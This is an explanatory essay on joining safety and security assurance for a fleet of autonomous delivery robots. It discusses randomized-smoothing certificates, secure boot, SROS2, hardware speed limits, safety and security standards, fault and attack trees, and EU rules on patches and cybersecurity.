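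For learned models, randomized smoothing is the closest thing to a probabilistic safety proof against an attacker. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer adds different random noise to many copies of a camera image, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer.

If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B, no change to the image smaller than

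R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The computer has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 299 noisy copies of an image all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Repeating this for every image takes a lot of computation for a robot that handles ten images a second.

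This certificate is probabilistic, but its only randomness comes from noise the defender adds. As in the worst-case proof for hostile pedestrians, the company doesn't need to estimate how often people attack.

The certified radius of 0.58 is tiny. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is three times too large. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.58 would alter each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. A printed patch or paper sign changes the image far more than that. Other researchers have produced certificates for patches up to a fixed size, but an attacker can print a bigger one. The certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, so a model that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow could be certified to keep making that mistake.

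### Checking what the robot runs

Most of the protection on a real robot comes from ordinary engineering. With secure boot, the processor starts from a small program that nobody can change, which checks a digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the learned model. If every stage does its check, this stops altered software from surviving a restart, but it does not stop an intruder who changes a program in memory while it runs, or a thief who uses a voltage glitch.

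Updates need the same kind of signature. The company signs each update with a private key that never leaves its offices, and the robots carry only the matching public key, so taking a robot apart does not help anyone forge an update. The robots must also refuse old versions, because an attacker could send them a genuine old update with a known flaw. The private key is a valuable target because anyone who steals it can install software on all 10,000 robots.

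Fast updates are also hard to reconcile with the safety proof. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A changed program may need another 3 million clean missions, which would take the whole fleet 30 days at 100,000 missions a day. Dantas and colleagues say that changing one line of aircraft software can cost millions of dollars in new certification, and they suggest rechecking only the parts of the argument that an update affects. This is sensible for a repair to the Bluetooth program if the company can show that the program does not affect how the robot moves.

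### Protecting messages inside the robot

The DDS protocol beneath ROS 2 lets any program join the robot's message network by default. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of tools for restricting access. They give each program, or group of programs, a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the topics it can read or publish, so an outsider's program could no longer publish a false speed setting. The tools can also encrypt all messages.

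The tools can write the lists of permissions automatically by watching a running robot. This saves a lot of work, but a function that nobody used during the recording, such as an emergency stop, could lack permission to send its message. SROS2 also had no dedicated tool for getting the keys onto the robots safely. In a survey of ROS users that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% said they had invested at all.

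Encryption also takes computing time. In *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018), Jongkil Kim and colleagues measured slower message delivery and lower throughput with security switched on. The time needed depends mainly on the amount of data. Four cameras on the robot, each producing 15 uncompressed 1280-by-720-pixel images a second, would generate about 166 megabytes a second. A processor core that encrypts one gigabyte a second (an assumed but realistic speed) would spend a sixth of its time on this, and the programs that receive the images would need about as much time to decrypt them. Encrypting fifty short speed commands a second takes almost no time. A company with a slow processor could therefore encrypt the commands and only sign the images, since SROS2 allows different settings for different topics.

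None of this helps if the intruder takes over a program allowed to send speed commands, because its messages carry a valid certificate and the motor driver accepts them.

### Limits that software cannot change

A company can plan for an intruder eventually controlling the main computer by putting the safety functions on a small, separate controller. This controller could have its own distance sensor and motor power switch, and no network connection. The main computer could signal it to stop the robot but could not make it ignore an obstacle. The separation works only if intruders cannot change the controller, as the default password on the MiR-100's safety controller showed.

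The safest limits are built into hardware that has no program to change. If the delivery robot's motor turns at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute, a 20:1 gear reduces this to 150 at the wheel. With a wheel circumference of 0.6 metres, the robot cannot drive faster than 1.5 metres per second on level ground, whatever software it runs. At that speed, a 40 kg robot carries 45 joules of energy into a collision, compared with 720 joules at 6 metres per second.

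Engineers have some data on how much force, pressure and energy a person can withstand. Feng and colleagues point to the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. Those limits are meant for factory robots and healthy adult workers, so robots used around toddlers and frail pensioners would need stricter ones.

A physical limit greatly strengthens the safety argument because it holds for every program an intruder could install. In the earlier fleet example, a compromise once every ten years caused harm on 1% of a day's missions and added 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk per mission, well above the threshold. If slower, weaker robots cut that share to 0.01%, the same attack would add only 0.027 × 10⁻⁶. The company would still not know how often attacks will happen, but even if they were ten times as frequent as it assumed, the added risk would remain far below the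 threshold.

This works for a pavement delivery robot because it never needs to go fast. A car has to be able to reach 100 km/h and brake hard, so no gear or fuse can make it harmless if an intruder takes control. Even with this protection, the robot could roll slowly into the road in front of a cyclist.

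## Why the two are kept apart, and the case for joining them

A gear that caps a robot's speed protects pedestrians from both software bugs and hijackers. Few other measures serve safety and security so easily. Safety and security engineers mostly work to different standards, collect different evidence and answer to different assessors, and some of their reasons are good.

### The reasons for separation

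For a safety proof, the most important reason to keep the two apart is that nobody knows how often attacks will happen. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, point out that numerical safety arguments rely on the probabilities of faults, and that these calculations "no longer make sense" once attacks are included. They list finding a replacement as an unsolved problem. An engineer can run a thousand motors until they fail and predict how the next thousand will behave, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers drop methods that have stopped working and look for new ones.

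This is true only of some attacks. Many unconnected people kick, steal or tip over delivery robots, and a company with 10,000 robots could count these incidents and forecast next year's total fairly well, much as insurers do with burglary. This method doesn't work for a skilled attack on the whole fleet, which depends on what a few people decide to do. The company can reasonably leave that attack out of the average, but it shouldn't then present the result as the robot's total risk, because omitting the attack gives the same number as assuming its risk is zero.

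Another reason is that the two jobs need different people. According to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019), safety engineers value openness and assume that the operator means well, while security engineers keep details secret and assume an intelligent opponent. Security teams tend to be small and short of qualified staff, so their members can't attend every meeting of the safety teams, which are often large and well established. A detailed safety case can also help an attacker, since it explains how the machine could hurt somebody and what is supposed to prevent it.

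These are good reasons to have two teams, but not for the teams to avoid each other. Nigam and colleagues note that safety engineers' diagrams of how failures combine also show a penetration tester where a single broken part would cause an accident. Without these diagrams, the tester has to work this out from scratch. Only the diagrams' probabilities are of little use to the tester, because they describe how likely parts are to break by chance.

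Timing is another reason to keep safety and security apart. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) explains that assessors expect a certified machine's safety case to remain valid until there is a major change to the machine or its use. Security engineers, however, may have to respond to a new flaw in any week. Johnson and Kelly add that several major patches can come out before the analysis can be redone. If every patch reopened the safety proof, the company might never finish it.

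But a safety case can still appear valid after the robot has become easier to attack. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, warn that protections weaken as attackers improve, and that this may shorten the working life of equipment. The assumption that nobody can alter the robot's software could therefore have a review date, just as brake pads have a replacement date, because it also becomes less reliable over time.

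The best argument for separation is that it leaves engineers with a question they can answer. He and colleagues want engineers to keep lowering the threshold in the proof as the system improves, and at each step the proof either succeeds or fails. By contrast, the unified definition of safety in Feng and colleagues requires a system to remain controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned despite faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in its models. They suggest ways to measure each property, such as how quickly a hardware interlock responds, but they give no overall score or pass mark, so a company could work towards this definition for years without knowing whether it had met it.

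The drawback of a limited answer is that people forget its limits. A city official who reads "less than one failure in a million missions" may never see that the figure excludes attacks. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) observe in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* that companies tend to aim for approval by a certification authority rather than for safety under all conditions, including attacks. A product can meet every safety standard and still have a security hole that could cause an accident.

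### One missed cyclist, three standards

The main standards for cars and industrial equipment divide up the causes of harm.

| Standard | Used for | Cause of harm | How engineers grade the risk or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Faults in electronics and software | Levels A to D, from severity, exposure and how well a driver could react |
| ISO 21448 | Cars | Functions that work as designed but cannot cope with the situation | Targets that the carmaker sets and justifies |
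| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cars | Attacks | Impact and feasibility |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control | Faults | Levels 1 to 4, from the probability of dangerous failure |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control | Attacks | Levels 1 to 4, from the attacker's skill and resources |

When a self-driving car's LiDAR misses a cyclist, the cause determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers a broken circuit in the sensor, ISO 21448 covers a stray reflection that confuses a working sensor, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers someone aiming a laser at the sensor.

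The two industrial scales both use numbered levels, but they measure different things. At level 3 of IEC 61508, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. At level 3 of IEC 62443, a system should resist attackers who have sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control. A level on one scale can't be converted into a level on the other, because a safety controller with a very low failure rate can still have a default password.

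Hänninen and colleagues wrote that ISO 26262 did not mention security, which was true of the 2011 edition. The second edition, published at the end of 2018, calls for continuing communication between carmakers' safety and cybersecurity teams, but leaves the cybersecurity work to other standards. Under IEC 61508, engineers must consider malicious action when they list hazards. If they find an attack reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a separate threat analysis and refers them to IEC 62443.

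Standards also change slowly. According to Hänninen and colleagues, about ten years usually pass between versions. Most of the vision-language-action models in current research are newer than that.

The researchers tested the effect of the split on a set of vehicles that carry material in an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of the vehicles remotely, so work can resume while dust and gas from blasting still make the tunnels dangerous for people. The researchers first analysed the hazards under IEC 62061, a safety standard for machinery, then extended the analysis to include deliberate misuse and "quite easily" found new hazards. The original method had missed these hazards because they were not caused by failures. The evidence is useful but limited, because the researchers were testing their own method and did not report the number or severity of the new hazards.

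### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that safety systems have lost the isolation that once protected them. Engineers now build these systems from ordinary computers and network equipment, and the supposed gap between them and the internet often does not exist. The paper's subtitle, "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", has become the slogan of those who want to join the two fields.

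To see how much would have to change, they took an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. Its top claim is that the pump works properly in use. This rests on smaller claims that the pump is set up correctly, the staff are trained, the hospital's pump is equivalent to the one evaluators examined, and it will keep working. They then asked what support each claim would need if somebody were trying to make it false.

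Several claims kept their wording but needed more evidence. The claim of equivalence, for example, used to require only evidence that the factory had made no mistakes, but now the hospital also needs a reason to believe that nobody tampered with the pump on the way. The evidence itself may also be unreliable, because an attacker could alter a testing tool so that it fails to report a fault. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the safety case would have to address security explicitly. Two of the three worked for Adelard, which sells a tool for writing safety cases, so they had some commercial interest in longer ones. The proof for the delivery robot depends on a similar claim of equivalence.

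Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. It would make every networked robot unsafe, because nobody can show that such a robot has no security flaws. A blog post from Imperial College London mentions the opposing view that designers can use insecure components in a safe system if they limit what those components can do. The slow delivery robot with a geared motor is a partial example. But someone must still check that an intruder can't get around the limit, which takes knowledge of both safety and security. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) makes the more defensible claim that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security.

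Netkachova and Bloomfield also give an example in which joint analysis would make a machine look safer. In 2013, Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to show what he said was a way to hijack an aeroplane with an Android phone. A joint safety case would require evidence that the simulator matched a real aircraft, and they say this check would have shown that the attack could not work on certified flight systems.

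They also argue that customers don't want to pay for two sets of assurance work, or to learn late in a project that a security measure interferes with a safety function and that engineers must redesign both.

### Two barriers on one controller

Backup systems are a good example of how an attacker can undermine a safety calculation. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot. Its obstacle detection should slow it down, and if that doesn't work, a protective stop should cut the power to the motors. Each fails one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

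10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million such encounters.

Now suppose that both functions run on the same controller, and that in a fraction c of encounters an intruder controls it and has switched both off. The probability that neither works is then

c + (1 − c) × 10⁻⁸

If c is also 10⁻⁸, the risk doubles. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, this value of c corresponds to an intruder controlling one robot for one day every 27 years. If an intruder controls one robot in the same fleet for one day every 100 days, c is about one in a million and the risk is roughly 100 times the original figure. A third safety function on the same controller would reduce the random part from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² but leave c unchanged.

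A careful safety engineer wouldn't claim 10⁻⁸, because a power fault or a software bug could disable both functions. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 usually assume that some share of failures has a common cause. If that share is 2%, both functions fail together about twice in a million encounters, which is 200 times the figure for independent failures. Attacks therefore matter less than the simple calculation suggests, but an intruder who controlled the whole fleet for one day every 1,370 years would still double this higher figure.

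The obvious remedy is to put the two functions on separate controllers. This helps a great deal against random faults but somewhat less against attackers, because whoever has broken into one controller is most likely to try the other. The Triton intruders, for example, targeted a plant's separate safety controllers.

Johnson and colleagues point out that extra equipment also gives attackers more targets. Nigam and colleagues give the example of a car's airbag that fires only if a program called a voter gets the same result from the crash sensor and the gyroscope. This prevents one faulty sensor from setting off the airbag, but an attacker who controls the voter can set it off without feeding false data to either sensor.

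Feng and colleagues extend this argument from backup systems to the whole machine. Because the sensors, model and motors form a single loop, a disturbance in one layer can cause harm in another. In one example, a laser pulse makes the model detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle brakes hard. Ma and colleagues add that actions which are safe one at a time can combine into a dangerous sequence, so checking each action or layer separately isn't enough.

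This is a good argument for analysing the whole loop, but it does not support putting accidents and attacks into one failure rate. Feng and colleagues describe their examples as illustrations and do not estimate how often such chains of events occur, so anyone calculating a single rate would still have to guess.

### Two teams with agreed exchanges

Johnson and Kelly propose a middle way, which they call independent co-assurance. The safety and security teams keep their own methods, but they agree on shared terms, link their findings and exchange information at fixed points. On the delivery robot, the exchanges might look like this:

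| Stage | What the safety team provides | What the security team provides |
|---|---|---|
| First design | Accidents to prevent, and parts that must not fail together | Parts that an attacker could reach |
| Detailed design | The longest delay that each safety function can tolerate | The delay that each security check would add |
| Before release | Every assumption in the safety proof | Evidence for each assumption, with a review date |
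| In use | Accidents and near misses that no known fault explains | New flaws, patches and signs of intrusion |

The last exchange might have exposed the Triton intruders sooner.

To try out part of the method, Johnson and colleagues looked for links between 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 requirements from Common Criteria, a widely used security standard. They modelled these links with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of one condition depends on others. This was a paper exercise, so it does not show that teams who work this way build safer machines. Some aerospace and medical-device standards already include exchanges of this kind, though Johnson and colleagues consider those the bare minimum.

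The method depends on people recognizing which news matters to the other team. Someone who finds a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth program may not realize that it could affect braking if they forget that both programs run on the same computer.

STPA-Sec helps the teams find such connections. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it by extending STPA, a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. The engineers first decide which losses to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian. They then draw the robot's control loops and ask how each command could be dangerous. A "stop" command could be missing when the robot needs to stop, arrive too late or end too soon. It could also arrive when stopping is dangerous, such as halfway across a road.

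Finally, the team asks what could cause each of these situations, whether by accident or on purpose. The "stop" command might be missing because mud covers a sensor, a laser hides the pedestrian, or an intruder blocks the message. The team doesn't need to estimate how often people attack robots, which makes the method well suited to joint work. But the method doesn't show how an intruder would get in. Johnson and Kelly cite a test on a real automotive project in which the method showed significant limitations. It worked best early in the design and was not sufficient on its own.

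The teams can also combine their diagrams. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces it back to basic faults. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. An attack tree breaks down an attacker's goal in the same way. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 methods of modelling safety and security together, most of them based on these trees. The simplest method takes a basic fault, such as a door lock that fails, and adds the ways somebody could cause it deliberately.

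In the earlier example, a collision requires both the obstacle detection and the protective stop to fail. If the engineers consider only independent faults, every combination in the tree that leads to a collision contains at least two events. If they also consider an intruder in the shared controller, that one event is enough to cause a collision. They can see this weakness without assigning any probabilities.

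Probabilities are harder to combine because the two kinds of tree often treat OR gates differently. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways into the robot, each with a 10% chance of success. The fault-tree rule gives a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one works. Attack trees commonly assume the attacker picks one way in, and use only the highest chance, 10%. The 27% figure is right if the attacker has time to try all three, and the 10% figure if the attacker gets a single attempt, so the engineers have to decide which they expect.

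Attacks that succeed only if some unlikely fault also happens pose a further problem. Kolb and colleagues describe a method whose designers consider such attacks very unlikely to cause an accident. That judgment is reasonable for an attacker who stands at a window with a laser for an afternoon, but malware can stay in the robot for months and act when the fault happens.

The survey covers work up to 2020 and concludes that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact. None of the 14 methods introduced a new way to represent a conflict between the two.

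### A password on the emergency stop

Safety and security measures can support each other or conflict. A code that proves who sent a message also detects accidental corruption, so Nigam and colleagues suggest that engineers could drop the separate checksum. The standard example of a conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues also mention passwords that protect patients' records but slow down staff in an emergency.

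Suppose a delivery robot has caught a dog's lead and is dragging the dog along the pavement. A passer-by presses the red button on the robot's lid, but can't stop the robot if the button requires a password. Even an employee who knows the password might take ten seconds to enter it, and at 1.5 metres per second the robot would travel another 15 metres. A password is unsuitable because ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the function to be available at all times.

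Pranksters can press a button that has no password, and a robot that stops in the wrong place can cause an accident. Suppose the button would prevent ten injuries a year and pranksters would press it 1,000 times a year (both figures are invented). Leaving out the password is then safer unless more than one prank in 100 leads to an injury.

A single false stop command sent over the internet could stop all 10,000 robots, some of them in the middle of a road, whereas a prankster on the pavement can stop only one at a time. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that trains and power plants are fairly easy to disable on purpose because their designers make them stop when something goes wrong. The company should therefore let anyone press the button but require proof of identity for remote stops and for restarting a robot. A login failure could still delay a remote stop in a real emergency.

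### A patch that voids the certificate

Suppose the company learns that attackers know about a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth program. The company has a patch ready, but the robot's certificate covers only the current software, and repeating the 3 million test missions would take 30 days.

If the company installs the patch at once, it takes the risk that the patch contains a bug. Say there is a 1% chance of a bug that makes accidents ten times as common. The fleet now causes up to 0.1 harms a day, so the bug would add 0.9 a day, and the expected extra harm over 30 days is

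0.01 × 0.9 × 30 = 0.27

If the company waits, attackers might take over the fleet and cause 1,000 harms, as in the earlier fleet example. Waiting is then safer only if the chance of that attack within 30 days is below 0.27/1,000, or about one in 3,700. Even if the patch were certain to contain the bug, waiting would be safer only if the chance of attack were below 2.7%. If attackers already know about the flaw, the company should probably install the patch.

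It could instead switch off Bluetooth for a month, if technicians can manage without it, or keep the robots in their depots. It could also try the patch on 100 robots for a day. If they completed a thousand missions without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence that the new failure rate is below about 0.3% per mission. That would rule out a disastrous bug, but not one that makes accidents ten times as common.

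Whether a patch voids a certificate depends on the rules. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require new protective measures. A manufacturer that plans for security patches can therefore issue many of them without a full new assessment. UN Regulation 156 takes a similar approach for cars. The authority approves the carmaker's process for updates, and the carmaker checks whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. These rules largely settle the legal problem, but the statistical problem remains.

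### Where the rules now join

Several recent rules and standards require or encourage companies to consider attacks as part of safety. The EU dates in the table come from the laws as adopted.

| Rule or standard | Date | Connection between safety and security | Applies to the delivery robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since January 2021 | A carmaker must manage the risk of attacks to get a vehicle approved | No |
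| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Guidance on using AI in safety functions | Only as advice |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published February 2025 | Covers cybersecurity where it affects the safety of industrial robots | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks that could create danger | Probably |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must keep connected products secure after sale | Yes, if sold in the EU |

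None of these requires a combined figure for accidents and attacks. They keep the two kinds of evidence separate and make the company show that it has considered both, which is close to what Johnson and Kelly recommend.

UN Regulation 155 has had the most time to have an effect. It requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, and the certificate is valid for at most three years. The regulation has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, so an authority can refuse to approve a car whose maker has neglected cybersecurity, even if its brakes work perfectly. The United States is not part of this approval system.

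Feng and colleagues exaggerate when they call ISO/IEC TR 5469 a "decisive departure" from the historical separation of the two fields. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It is mainly about how to use AI in or alongside safety functions, and deliberately misleading inputs are one of several risks it discusses.

The Machinery Regulation goes further because it is binding law. It replaces a 2006 directive and makes protection against tampering an essential health and safety requirement. Manufacturers must protect the software and data that safety depends on against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, whether legitimate or not. If a robot hit a cyclist, an investigator could use this evidence to check whether somebody had altered the robot beforehand, provided the intruder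 had not also altered the evidence.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device, but not cars that already fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must issue security fixes separately from new features. That should make the patch problem easier, because a small fix to the Bluetooth program is much simpler to assess than an update that also changes how the robot drives.

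The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety testing laboratory, believe that the act covers most advanced uses of AI in robots and that there are not yet good technical ways to meet its cybersecurity requirements. They also point out that a permanent network connection for controlling and updating a fleet is a security risk in itself. But a company that has to fix its robots quickly will find it hard to do without one.
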